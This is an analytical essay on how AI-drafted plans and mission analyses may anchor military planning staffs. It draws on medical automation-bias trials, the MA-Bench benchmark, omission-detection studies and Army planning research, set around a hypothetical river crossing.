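Participants in these experiments mostly worked alone, for minutes, on problems that needed no training. Many had to produce as many ideas as possible, whereas a planning staff needs two or three plans that work, so some narrowing is part of its job.

Officers also share a doctrine, so their plans might already vary less than the ideas of strangers recruited online, and a model would have less variety to remove. A model working from the same doctrine might also draft the plan they would have written anyway. A close match between their plan and the draft would then be weak evidence that the draft influenced them.

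A staff's ideas vary mainly because its officers have different specialties. In planning a river crossing, an engineer officer might start with where the banks are low, an artillery officer with what the guns can reach, and a logistics officer with the roads. In Dong and Yakura's experiment, non-native speakers working without AI produced a more varied set of metaphors than native speakers did, but the difference was no longer detectable when both groups saw AI metaphors first. Officers' specialties might similarly matter less if they all read the same AI draft before thinking about the crossing. The writers in the experiment never met, though, and a skeptical engineer in a planning meeting might persuade the others to depart from the draft.

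A commander's guidance can narrow the options before the staff consults a model. If the commander has ruled out a night crossing, a staff that ignores night crossings is following guidance, not fixating on a draft. The same guidance will narrow the model's answers if an officer includes it in the prompt, so the staff may blame the model for a limit the commander set, or fail to notice that a limit came from the model.

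Both kinds of narrowing are more dangerous when there is an enemy. It is harmless for nine people to invent the same toy, but an enemy who sees several brigades attack at the most obvious bridge will know where to put the artillery for the next one. An enemy with access to a similar model could also ask it where the brigade is likely to cross. The staff's wargame offers some protection, since a predictable plan should do badly there. But if the staff has only prepared assaults at the bridge, it can learn from the wargame that they are predictable and still not think of the downstream crossing.

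## What happens to doctors' diagnoses when they see an AI's suggestion?

Nobody seems to have run a trial in which some planning staffs get a sound AI draft and others get a flawed one. Medical researchers have run such trials with doctors, whose diagnoses they can mark right or wrong.

### Errors planted in ChatGPT's advice

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They could consult GPT-4o's recommendation for each case, along with ordinary medical references. For half of the doctors, chosen at random, the researchers had planted errors in three of the recommendations.

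Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. They scored the differential diagnosis (the list of diseases that could explain the symptoms), the evidence for and against each disease, and the proposed next steps. The researchers also counted how often a doctor's first-choice diagnosis was correct.

| Measure | Sound advice on all six cases | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference |
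|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

The uncertainty is considerable with so few doctors. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in reasoning scores runs from 8.3 to 19.7 points.

These averages include the three cases in which both groups got sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the raw drop of 14.4 points in correct first choices implies a drop of about 29 points on the cases with flawed advice. Using GPT-4o was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted it, so the drop was probably even larger among doctors who read the flawed advice.

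The 101st Airborne's officers credited training and discipline with catching errors in AI-written orders. The trial casts doubt on whether training is enough, but it had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may still have helped. Another trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a warning signal on 72 AI-trained physicians.

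Qazi and colleagues attribute the drop to automation bias, but the scores can't distinguish that from anchoring or ordinary persuasion. An equally fluent and wrong note from a colleague might have misled just as many doctors. The trial also doesn't show that these doctors would have done better without AI, because both groups had it.

### How far pathologists move toward the AI's figure

Pathologists often estimate the percentage of tumor cells in a tissue sample. An error can matter a great deal, because a genetic test may miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumor.

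Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts make this estimate for 20 images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the estimates with an AI program's figure on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a time limit of ten seconds each. The program was a working cell detector, not a language model. About half of its figures were very accurate, and the rest contained substantial errors.

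The researchers then modeled each final estimate as a weighted mix of the expert's earlier estimate, with a weight of 0.55, and the AI's figure, with a weight of 0.44. An expert who first said 20% and then saw an AI figure of 40% would, on average, end up at about 29%.

| Condition | Weight of own earlier estimate | Weight of AI's figure |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| No time limit | 0.57 | 0.41 |
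| Ten seconds per image | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| AI closer to the truth than the expert | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| AI further from the truth than the expert | 0.64 | 0.30 |

Experts still moved toward the AI's figure when it was worse than their own, though much less strongly. This looks better than the result in the ordinary advice studies, where people gave good and bad advisers fairly similar weight.

However, some of the apparent pull may not come from seeing the AI's figure. The experts assessed each image afresh after two weeks, and a second look can change an estimate even without advice. If the AI's figure is accurate and the expert's second look is careful, both estimates will be close to the truth and therefore close to each other. The model would then assign the AI's figure some weight even if the expert had never seen it, and more weight when the AI was accurate. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge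 that such weights are hard to interpret when the person and the adviser work from the same information. The study had no group that repeated the task without AI, so it can't show how large this problem is, but 0.44 is probably an overestimate of the pull.

The experts' average error fell with the AI, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. But the researchers also checked whether each estimate was on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. By that measure, the experts switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one 38 times and from a wrong answer to the AI's right one 29 times.

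Both results can be true. An expert who moves from 70% to 55% when the truth is 50% becomes much more accurate without crossing the 25% threshold. Another who moves from 27% to 24% when the truth is 26% becomes only slightly less accurate, but may wrongly rule out the test.

Planning staffs also use thresholds. A model's draft could improve a staff's estimates of enemy strength on average and still lead the staff to count two enemy companies at the bridge when there are three. The staff might then send six companies when the Army's three-to-one minimum requires nine.

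The 38 harmful switches are 7% of the 560 estimates made with AI. That is close to the rates of 6% to 11% in a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues of older medical decision aids. Rosbach and colleagues cite that review and a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that wrong computer advice raised the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgment by 26%.

There were 19 harmful switches with the ten-second limit and 19 without it, but the final estimates in those cases were off by an average of 28 points with the limit, compared with 19 points without it. Together with the higher weight on the AI's figure, this is modest evidence that hurried people rely more on AI. But a countdown on a single image is very different from the pressure of having 40 minutes to develop COAs.

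More experienced experts relied on the AI less. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its figure), reliance fell by about 0.06 with each higher band of experience, across four bands from under five years to over fifteen. Experts also felt more confident when they had the AI, and those who felt more confident with it tended to rely on it more. An officer's confidence in a plan built on an AI draft may therefore be a poor sign of how carefully the officer checked it.

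### When the AI is the better diagnostician

Being pulled toward an adviser's answer is useful if the adviser is usually right and you are not. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) accompanied a paper in *Science* on MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses simulated patients by asking about their history, ordering tests and revising its diagnosis as results come in. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), the system does this by simulating a panel of clinical experts who work on the case together.

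The system's hardest test was a set of 304 complex cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published. Microsoft also tried it on emergency cases of a more ordinary kind. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the results:

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians with references | Physicians without references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex | 83% | 36% | 22% |

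On the emergency cases, MAI-DxO was right 80% of the time and physicians 47%. *Study shows LLMs can diagnose ER patients more accurately than physicians* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes a separate study in *Science* that tested an older model, OpenAI's o1, and also found that the AI did better.

The complex cases are much stranger than most of what a general physician sees. Microsoft also compared its system with individual physicians, not with teams of specialists, and the patients were simulated, so the results don't show whether real patients would get better treatment. But a gap of 33 points on the more typical cases is hard to dismiss. A general physician who became suspicious of such a system whenever it disagreed with them would probably make more mistakes than one who simply accepted its answers.

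The scores are for the system working alone, and doctors don't automatically benefit from using a system more accurate than they are. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six cases. The median reasoning score was 76% for physicians who could use GPT-4 and 74% for those with only conventional references. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

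The physicians may have rejected good advice, or they may have received worse answers than the researchers did. They wrote their own prompts, while the researchers had carefully developed the one they used to test GPT-4 alone. In either case, the physicians got very little of the available benefit. An army that worried only about anchoring could end up with staffs that ignore a good model.

### When deferring improves accuracy

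Whether deferring to an AI helps depends mainly on the cases where one of them is right and the other is wrong. Take 100 emergency cases and Microsoft's figures, with the AI right in 80 and the doctor in 47. If they make their mistakes independently, the cases divide roughly like this:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 38 | 9 |
| Doctor wrong | 42 | 11 |

A doctor who always adopts the AI's diagnosis gains 42 correct answers and loses 9, which raises accuracy from 47% to 80%. A doctor who adopts it at random half the time gains 21 and loses 4.5, which raises accuracy to 63.5%.

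Doctors don't choose at random. Let *h* be the share of the 42 cases in which the doctor rightly switches to the AI's answer, and *k* the share of the 9 cases in which the doctor wrongly switches. The number of correct diagnoses is then 47 + 42*h* − 9*k*. A doctor who accepted all nine of the AI's harmful errors would still make more correct diagnoses than without the AI by accepting at least ten of its 42 corrections.

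Suppose a specialist is right in 90 of the 100 cases while the AI is still right in 80. If their mistakes are again independent, the AI can correct the specialist in only 8 cases and can mislead them in 18. The specialist's accuracy is 90 + 8*h* − 18*k*, so always deferring lowers it to 80%. But the less accurate AI can still help a specialist who can often tell when it is wrong. One who accepts six of the eight good corrections and only three of the 18 bad ones reaches 93%.

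The mistakes probably aren't independent, because some cases are hard for everyone. That would reduce the 42 and the 9 by the same amount, so the net gain from always deferring would still be 33.

The same reasoning applies to the planted-error trial. Its doctors were right 90.5% of the time with sound advice and, assuming the flawed cases were no harder than the others, about 62% of the time with flawed advice. When a fraction *e* of the advice is flawed, their expected accuracy is therefore about 90.5 − 28.8*e* percent.

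Qazi and colleagues put flaws in half of the recommendations they gave one group, a far higher rate than most people would expect from a current model. If one recommendation in twenty were flawed, the doctors' accuracy would be about 89%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how accurate they would be without the advice. If they would be right 75% of the time, the advice helps if fewer than about 54% of the recommendations are flawed. If they would be right 85% of the time, the limit is about 19%.

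This assumes that doctors check advice just as carefully when errors are rare, and they may not. It also counts every mistake equally, although missing a heart attack is far worse than misnaming a rash. A military staff might reasonably reject a tool that slightly improves most of its estimates but occasionally leaves two companies stranded on the far bank of a river.

### Is a diagnosis like a course of action?

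A differential diagnosis resembles a set of COAs in some ways. It is a short list of candidates, and the doctor is supposed to keep several open until the evidence distinguishes between them. Doctors and military planners can both stop searching too soon once they have an early favorite.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes how an earlier version of Microsoft's system guarded against anchoring. One language model played five doctors. One of them ranked the three most likely diagnoses, and another, "Dr. Challenger", looked for signs of anchoring and proposed tests that could disprove the leading diagnosis. The intelligence officer plays a similar role to Dr. Challenger in a staff's wargame. Dr. Challenger protects the AI from anchoring on its own first idea, but a doctor could still anchor on the AI's final diagnosis.

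A model can also be better at picking an answer than at listing the alternatives. Researchers at Mass General Brigham tested 21 models, including GPT-5, on 29 cases that unfolded in stages. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports that every model got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time, but that the models did poorly at listing the possible diagnoses (the differential). HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes the same pattern.

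The researchers ran these tests in 2025, so newer models may do better. If the pattern carries over to planning, a model's first COA could be quite good while its second and third were too weak to be worth comparing with it. A staff that trusted the whole list because the first plan was good would end up with throwaway COAs that nobody intended.

In another respect, a diagnosis is more like the enemy estimate than a COA. The doctor is working out what is already wrong with the patient, much as the intelligence officer works out what the enemy is doing. The staff students faced this kind of problem when they used Claude to judge which of five COAs the enemy was following. A COA is a decision about what to do, so it is closer to a treatment plan, which these trials mostly didn't test.

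The difference matters because a diagnosis has a true answer. Nori and colleagues compared each diagnosis with the one published for the case and scored it from one to five. A score of four counted as correct, because an answer that close would leave the patient's treatment largely unchanged. Plans for the river crossing can't be scored this way because there is no correct answer to compare them with.

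The deference calculation needs accuracy figures, and there are none without a true answer. The Air Force's evaluators could judge whether an option was viable, but an AI's suggestion can move a staff from an excellent plan to a merely viable one without lowering the viability score. A doctor who fails to consider a second disease does no harm if the first diagnosis is correct, but a staff that considers only one workable plan for the bridge may miss a much better one.

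The medical results therefore apply best to factual errors in a draft. Researchers could plant a wrong bridge count or travel time in an AI-written COA and see how many staffs caught it, much as Qazi and colleagues did with diagnoses. I expect many staffs would miss some of these errors, although officers from several specialties reading the same draft should catch more than a doctor working alone. The trials are much weaker evidence about whether a sound draft would stop a staff from considering the downstream site.

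Doctors also get far more feedback than planners, though it is often late or missing. A biopsy or a patient's recovery can show a doctor whether the AI was right, and a doctor sees enough patients to learn which kinds of cases it handles badly. Many military plans are never carried out, and a brigade that storms a bridge won't find out how many casualties it would have taken by crossing downstream. Officers may therefore learn less from experience about when to trust a model than doctors do.

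Finally, an enemy can adapt to an army's plans, whereas a disease doesn't adapt to its diagnosis. So even a model with an excellent record in last year's exercises could start recommending plans that the enemy has learned to expect.

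## Can a staff be anchored before it has any course of action?

An army could bar its staffs from asking a model for COAs and still let the model draft parts of the mission analysis, as the 101st Airborne brigade did. A staff that takes its problem statement, assumptions, enemy estimate and criteria from a model may lose some options before it drafts a COA.

### Three lines that leave only the bridge

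Suppose a model reads the intelligence reports and the division's order to the river brigade, then drafts a mission analysis containing the three lines in the first column below. Each line is reasonable enough that a tired officer could have written it.

| Line in the model's draft | What the staff could have written | Plan that nobody then proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Problem: how to seize the highway bridge | How to get the division across the river | Send the division over a floating bridge downstream and leave the highway bridge to its defenders |
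| Assumption: the low banks won't bear the weight of tanks | Nobody knows how firm the low banks are, so engineers should check tonight | Any downstream crossing, including COA 2 |
| Most likely enemy action: hold the bridge and keep it standing for a counterattack | Hold the bridge and blow it up when the assault begins | A night raid to cut the wires to the explosives before the main assault |

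With all three lines in place, the staff can still write three COAs, but they will probably all be daylight or night assaults on the same bridge. Any suggestion to leave the bridge to its defenders will fail the suitability test, because the stated problem is how to seize it.

The problem statement is arguably the strongest anchor because it affects every COA at once. A second team that hasn't seen a model's COA can still think of the downstream crossing, but if the model drafts the problem statement, both teams start from it and keeping them apart doesn't help. The wargame may not help either, because the intelligence officer plays the enemy that the estimate describes. If the estimate is wrong about the explosives, the bridge will survive every turn.

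On the other hand, a problem statement is only a sentence or two long. The commander reads it, and anyone can check it against the division's order, which asks for a crossing without specifying the bridge. A detailed COA with a sketch may well anchor the officer who reads it more strongly. Nobody seems to have compared the two in an experiment, so the case for the problem statement as an anchor rests on how the planning procedure works.

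Research on how officers interpret reports gives this idea some support. In *FOCUS*, a study for the Army Research Institute, Sieck, Klein and colleagues (2007) gave six expert and six novice specialists in information operations situation reports based on peacekeeping in Bosnia. In one scenario, a sewage problem in a refugee camp led to cholera, which spread when refugees moved to another camp. All the participants looked for connections among the messages, including irrelevant ones that the researchers had mixed in.

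Sieck and colleagues concluded from this and later interviews that people fit information into a "frame", a story about what is going on, and that the frame affects which information they consider. For example, an officer who thinks of the operation as a fight for the bridge may treat a report of a few sentries downstream as a minor detail, while an officer looking for a way across the river could find it the most useful report of the day.

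The participants' frames came from their own experience, not from a draft. Experts were much more likely than others to ask good questions about evidence that didn't fit, so experience probably offers some protection. But the experts tried to understand the situation clearly before they started on courses of action, and a model that drafts the mission analysis takes over part of that work.

### Criteria that choose the winner

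COA 2, the downstream crossing, narrowly won the staff's unweighted comparison, partly because it leaves two places where vehicles can cross. Suppose the model's draft lists simplicity as a criterion instead of the number of crossing places. A night crossing with a diversion is harder to control than one assault at a bridge, so the matrix becomes:

| Criterion | COA 1 (bridge) | COA 2 (downstream) |
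|---|---|---|
| Casualties | 2 | 1 |
| Hours until the first tank company is across | 1 | 2 |
| Simplicity | 1 | 2 |
| Total (lower is better) | 4 | 5 |

COA 1 now wins, although nobody has changed a weight or an estimate. A list of criteria can also count the same advantage twice. If the model had kept the original three criteria and added "hours until the first supply convoy is across", the two COAs would probably have tied at six points each.

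Settling the criteria during mission analysis makes it harder for an officer to choose ones that favor a preferred COA, but it could also make a model's criteria harder to change. An officer who notices during the comparison that the criteria omit the number of crossing places will look as if they are trying to help COA 2.

Weighting criteria is easy to get wrong, even without a model. The Army's manual *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (Department of the Army, 2014) had errors in its instructions for this until a correction in April 2016.

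### How much of a mission analysis models get right

In *MA-Bench*, published in October 2026, Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues tested twenty language models on mission analysis. They wrote ten fictional crises set in real places. For each, a model received ten to twelve documents, such as orders, intelligence summaries, legal annexes and the commander's guidance, and had to write a brief of at most 3,000 words.

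Planning experts wrote 1,257 pass/fail requirements for the ten briefs. Some cover facts stated in a single document, such as the President's declaration of a no-fly zone in a scenario about protecting Cuban civilians. Others require an inference, such as recognizing the tension in that scenario between protecting civilians now and preparing for a regime change that nobody has authorized yet. About one requirement in eight describes a mistake to avoid, such as treating a moderately confident intelligence assessment as confirmed fact.

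The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right, counting the mistakes it avoided. Grok 4.6 got 58% and Claude Opus 5 got 56%. The table shows how often the sixteen main models met the positive requirements, including those for the steps that matter most for anchoring.

| Type of requirement | Share met |
|---|---|
| Fact stated in one document | 58% |
| Conclusion from several documents | 49% |
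| Judgment that the model has to infer | 33% |
| *By step* | |
| Constraints (what the force must and must not do) | 72% |
| Restated mission | 55% |
| Operational environment and threat | 48% |
| Assumptions | 42% |
| Objectives and COA evaluation criteria | 39% |

Models did best when they could carry material forward from the documents, and much worse on assumptions and criteria. Giving them more time to reason made little difference.

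About six in ten failures on the positive requirements were outright omissions. Fewer than 2% involved incorrect or unsupported statements, although the researchers' keyword method couldn't classify 28% of the failures. One brief by Claude Opus 5 referred to "willing regional partners" where the documents named seven governments. It cited the relevant paragraph three times but never listed the governments, so an officer who checked the citations would have found nothing wrong.

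The models also made three to five of the listed mistakes per brief. They made 44% of those listed for the section on known facts, compared with 27% across the whole brief, though only 13 requirements tested that section for mistakes. Such mistakes could be especially harmful for the river brigade. The staff knows that somebody should check an assumption, so if the draft lists the soft ground at the low banks as a fact instead, the engineers may never go and look.

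No human planners wrote briefs for comparison, so these scores don't show that a staff would do better. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues say a planning team takes a week or more to write a brief. A brigade staff with five hours to receive and analyze its mission might meet fewer than a third of the requirements for inferred judgments.

The length limit also makes the models look worse. The longest list had 170 requirements, which left about 18 words for each. Without the limit, the average score rose by about a tenth of the maximum score, and Claude Opus 5 moved from third place to first. The models could therefore supply some of what they had left out. But GPT-6 Astra's briefs tripled in length to about 7,000 words, and a hurried staff may not read that much carefully.

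Another model, GPT-5.6, graded the briefs. When a majority of four experienced planners agreed on a verdict, the model gave the same verdict 78% of the time. The planners split evenly on 26 of the 190 verdicts they graded, so whether a brief meets a requirement is sometimes a matter of opinion.

Three of the four authors, including both lead authors, work for Scale AI, which sells planning tools to the military. According to Breaking Defense (2025), the company leads Thunderforge, a Pentagon project to help staffs draft plans and run AI wargames of alternative COAs. A company that builds larger planning systems could benefit from a test on which a model working alone does badly, although low scores don't help promote language models. The authors released the documents, requirements and graded briefs, so others can check the results.

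### Why an omission is hard to catch by editing

An officer who edits a draft line by line can catch a wrong bridge count, but will notice a missing crossing site only if they already had it in mind.

Doctors face the same difficulty with notes that AI writes from their conversations with patients. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether a second model could find errors in such notes. They made 500 pairs, each containing a sound note and a copy with one fact removed, added or altered. They then measured how reliably AI reviewers rated the flawed copy lower, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Eight reviewer designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on missing ones.

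Rewording the instructions or having several reviewers vote didn't help much. It helped more to have the reviewer list the facts in the conversation and then check the note for each one. Two versions of this method flagged 25% and 37% of the notes that had omissions, and wrongly flagged 3% and 6% of the sound notes.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) describes a similar weakness in models that reviewed answer keys. Two small models caught 71% and 86% of planted wrong answers but only 10% and 15% of missing right ones. A larger model found 38% of the missing answers, but it also proposed more than five unnecessary additions to each correct key. These were old models, though a newer one still found extra answers more easily than missing ones. A staff that asks a second model to review the first one's mission analysis shouldn't rely on it to point out the low banks.

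It is less clear that people have this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors. But *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012), a reprint of a 1978 study, found that people were insensitive to what was missing from diagrams of how a system can fail. Experienced mechanics did no better than students. An experienced officer shown three possible enemy actions might therefore underestimate the chance of a fourth.

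People can fix an omission in a draft and still describe things the way the draft does. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) studied novices who edited AI-written descriptions of videos for blind viewers. One participant, working on a scene from the film *Tangled*, added that the heroine was hiding behind some clothes but kept the draft's term "the woman" instead of calling her Rapunzel. A staff might likewise add the low banks to its list of terrain features but leave the problem statement as "seize the highway bridge".

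Listing the facts first wouldn't necessarily catch that. Both of Fox and colleagues' improved methods failed when a missing fact still appeared elsewhere in the note. A list of facts from the source documents also can't include a judgment that none of the documents contains, and the models in MA-Bench were weakest on such judgments.

### The strategists who forgot Taiwan

The Army strategists' exercise of July 1, 2025, comes closest to a real case of a shared omission. Students in a basic course had to propose a US policy in response to a Chinese cyberattack, using Donovan, the same system the War College team used later that month. According to Wilcox and Metcalf, Taiwan did not appear in the scenario, the students' papers, or Donovan's output.

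The students did reject Donovan's first proposal, which was far more aggressive than the policy they finally chose, so they weren't anchored on how hard to hit back. They could see the aggression and object to it, but nothing in front of them prompted them to consider the question of Taiwan.

But the model probably didn't cause the omission. The lead facilitator had noticed that students' proposals had failed to address Taiwan ever since it became less prominent in the news, and Donovan failed to correct that existing gap.

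Wilcox and Metcalf go further and argue that no amount of prompting could have produced the insight, because language models depend on patterns in past data. That seems too strong. Plenty of writing about China and the United States discusses Taiwan, so a current model would very likely mention it if asked which regional interests the policy had overlooked. Wilcox and Metcalf don't report that anyone asked Donovan this. The exercise is better evidence that a model given a narrow problem may leave out considerations beyond it.

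### A chain of agents

A staff can also feed one model's summary into another model. Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment at the Army's Command and General Staff College in which two students built a chain of AI agents and compared its work with that of a 14-student staff.

One agent read the order, the doctrine and the commander's guidance, and produced facts, assumptions, tasks and risks. A second read the base order, its intelligence annex and relevant doctrine, and produced the enemy estimate. A third combined their outputs into a timeline, a problem statement, a mission statement and proposed criteria for evaluating COAs. A fourth, which had no direct access to the original scenario documents, turned all of this into a briefing.

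If the first agent in such a chain left out the low banks, the third could easily write a problem statement about the bridge, and the fourth would have no way to notice the omission. Small losses also compound. If each of three handoffs preserved 90% of the important points, only about 73% would reach the commander.

The students' briefing lacked elements such as a risk assessment, an omission the article attributes to the agents' instructions. Every staff officer expects a section on risk, so its absence is fairly easy to spot, but a crossing site missing from the terrain section would be much harder to notice.

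The agents took two hours, including an hour to set them up, compared with about five for the human staff. Their problem and mission statements were clearer and more concise than the students', and the whole briefing was rated 60% equivalent to the human one, or 90% without the graphics-heavy slides. But full equivalence meant an exact match with the human staff's products. By that standard, an agent would lose credit for a better problem statement that the staff hadn't thought of, but not for sharing one of the staff's blind spots. The experiment also stopped at mission analysis, so it doesn't show which COAs a staff would have developed from either briefing.

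### An enemy who thinks like the staff

Mirror-imaging means assuming that an opponent will reason as you would. An American officer who would want to keep a bridge for a counterattack may expect the enemy to leave it standing. But the enemy commander may care more about delaying the Americans than about counterattacking, and may have orders to blow up the bridge at the first shot.

A model could make this mistake more common if it reasons about every enemy the same way. In *Military Operational Thinking in an Age of Artificial Intelligence* (War on the Rocks, 2026), Sookermany and Slensvik, who teach at the Norwegian Defence Command and Staff College, argue that current military uses of AI fit one tradition of planning better than the others.

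They have in mind the Anglo-American tradition of looking for a "center of gravity", the main source of an opponent's strength. Planners break it down into capabilities, requirements and vulnerabilities to find the decisive points to attack. This suits software that finds patterns and maps networks. In the German tradition, the commander chooses where to concentrate as the battle develops, which is harder to put into a database. Soviet planners aimed to keep up pressure on the whole enemy system, in depth and over time. Chinese doctrine is also meant to disrupt the whole system, but Sookermany and Slensvik warn that Chinese commanders may reason differently at different levels of command.

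Suppose a staff decides that the enemy's strength at the river is the force holding the bridge. An enemy who plans in depth might regard that force as expendable, let the brigade take the bridge, and shell the division while its vehicles wait to cross. The staff would have identified a decisive point that matters little to the enemy.

Sookermany and Slensvik base their argument on teaching and exercises, not on tests of a model. In their exercises, student teams that followed standard procedures quickly reached similar center-of-gravity analyses and COAs. In several cases, teams that spent longer on the problem, for example by asking how the enemy's leaders understood risk, reached markedly different conclusions about what the operation had to achieve. They don't attribute the similarity to AI, so a standard template may be enough to produce it. A staff can ask a model to plan as a Soviet-trained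 commander would, though the essay offers no evidence on how well the model would do this.

Training models to score better on tests like MA-Bench could strengthen the preference. MA-Bench grades briefs against US joint doctrine. One requirement is to explain how protecting civilians would weaken the "Cuban center of gravity", and Claude Opus 5 failed it. Such training would teach models to reason more thoroughly in the American tradition. That would help a staff write a mission analysis its own headquarters would approve, but it might not help the staff predict an enemy who plans differently.

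### What a tired staff would have missed

The main counterargument is that staffs leave things out too. The river brigade's officers may have been awake for a day, while a model can read every annex in minutes. MA-Bench partly supports this, since models met 57% of the requirements that the experts rated critically important, compared with 38% of those rated important. The Small Wars Journal article says the agents also exposed hidden assumptions, but it gives no example.

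Suppose a thorough mission analysis would contain 100 points, of which the staff would find 60 on its own and the model would find 50. If they miss points independently, the two lists together contain 80, because the model finds half of the 40 that the staff missed. If they tend to miss the same points, as the strategists and Donovan did with Taiwan, the total could be close to 60.

A staff that only edits the model's list starts with 50 points and has to notice the other 50 itself. It matches its unaided total of 60 if it notices 10 of them, and it reaches 80 if it notices 30. A model's list could therefore help even a rather inattentive staff, despite its many omissions.

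But this counts every point equally. A staff that forgets the name of a partner government can get it with a phone call, but if it forgets the low banks, COA 2 drops out of the comparison. An edited list could therefore contain more points than the staff's own list and still leave the commander with a worse set of plans.

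## Do language models worsen or relieve the habit of favoring one course of action?

Staffs were giving commanders poor sets of plans long before they could use language models. Fallesen (1993), in *Overview of Army Tactical Planning Performance Research*, reports that a staff's three courses of action were sometimes called "best", "look-alike" and "throw-away". For the river brigade, the best might be the assault at the bridge, and the look-alike the same assault with a different battalion in the lead. The throw-away might be a crossing so far upstream that it would miss the 48-hour deadline. The commander would then have only one real option among the three plans briefed.

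### One favorite and two fillers

Fallesen, a researcher at the Army Research Institute, reviewed two decades of studies of Army planning. Several of them recorded how many options people considered.

| Who was planning | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| A division headquarters, over seven planning cycles | One COA in three cycles, two in the other four |
| A unit at the National Training Center, over three missions | Two COAs in two missions and one in the third, but only one feasible COA each time |
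| Two colonels at the Army War College, planning for a corps | At most two COAs, the second a revision of the first |
| Commanders in the Yom Kippur War of 1973 | More than one option, but they adopted the first one raised |

The colonels knew that writing a second COA so similar to the first went against their instructions. In every case researchers observed in another study, planners chose the first COA they had developed.

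These counts are small and more than thirty years old. Fallesen also organized the review around failures, so it tends to include staffs that fell short. Choosing the first COA doesn't prove bias, because experienced officers may think of their best plan first. Fallesen doubted that settling early did much harm.

More recent accounts describe the same habit but give no counts. Brender (2025), drawing on experience teaching the military decision-making process, describes staffs in *Risk-Decision Methodology* as accustomed to producing "a directed COA (with two throwaways)". The Company Leader's *Commander's Decisions* (2020) reports that many commanders at the National Training Center gave their staffs a single directed COA to save planning time. With a directed COA alone, everyone involved knows there is only one plan. Adding two throwaways uses up some of the time saved and makes it look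 as if the staff compared real alternatives.

Soldiers have complained about this habit for three decades, so it is probably common. But the evidence doesn't show whether it affects a third of staffs or nearly all of them.

There is even less evidence that staffs adjust the weights on their criteria to make a favorite win, though they have the opportunity. Tripling the weight on speed changed the winner in the river brigade's decision matrix. Brender recommends using the mission's greatest risks as criteria and always weighting risks to the mission above risks to the force, but leaves the size of the weights "completely at the planner's discretion". Nobody seems to have counted how often planners use that discretion to help a favorite.

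### Where the habit comes from

According to *A Lesson from History* (Chersicla, 2023), planners may write throwaway COAs to steer the commander toward the plan they prefer, because they think they already know what the commander wants, or because they don't have time to develop another serious plan.

Trying to steer a decision can backfire. Chersicla, an Army strategist, tells the story of Nicias, an Athenian general who opposed invading Sicily in 415 BC. Nicias tried to dissuade the Athenians by exaggerating how large a force they would need. They liked the larger plan better and sent Nicias as one of the commanders. The expedition was a disaster, and Nicias died on it. Chersicla concludes that planners should never present a course of action they aren't willing to carry out.

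Lack of time is a more understandable reason. The river brigade has time to wargame only two COAs, so an hour spent developing a third would look wasteful. If the staff believes the commander has already settled on the bridge, developing the second COA can look wasteful too.

Planners may also settle on a favored course of action very early. *Field Grade Tales From a Former OC/T* (From the Green Notebook, 2018), by a former training-center observer, describes operations officers who skip ahead to developing courses of action without considering what the enemy might do. The intelligence officer then complains that there is no time to contribute anything useful.

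A model can draft a COA in less than a minute, so staffs can largely no longer use a lack of writing time as an excuse. But the staff still needs time to test the COA, and faster drafting doesn't reduce the influence of a commander who has already hinted at the answer.

### Easier to edit than to create

In a Modern War Institute article, Barry and Wilcox, who teach at the Army War College, make the main argument that models will strengthen the habit. They quote a division operations officer who said that when people or experience are lacking in a crisis, it is often easier "to edit than create". They grant that improving a machine's "70 percent solution" may take some creativity, but they expect staffs under pressure to accept too much of what the machine produces.

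One officer's remark doesn't show what staffs do, but a model can give a hurried staff more reason to skip writing a second course of action (COA) by hand. Suppose the river staff needs 20 minutes to correct a model's draft and 90 minutes to write a COA by hand. Without the model, a second COA takes about as long as the first. With the model, writing a different COA by hand takes more than four times as long as correcting the draft.

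However, the staff can also ask the model to draft the second COA, which takes another minute plus 20 minutes of corrections. Replacing a draft therefore takes little more time than editing it, provided somebody thinks of crossing downstream. The experiments on fixation suggest that thinking of the alternative is the difficult part. If nobody does, an officer will probably just ask for two more COAs, and the model may supply variations on an assault at the same bridge, such as attacking at dawn, at night or behind smoke.

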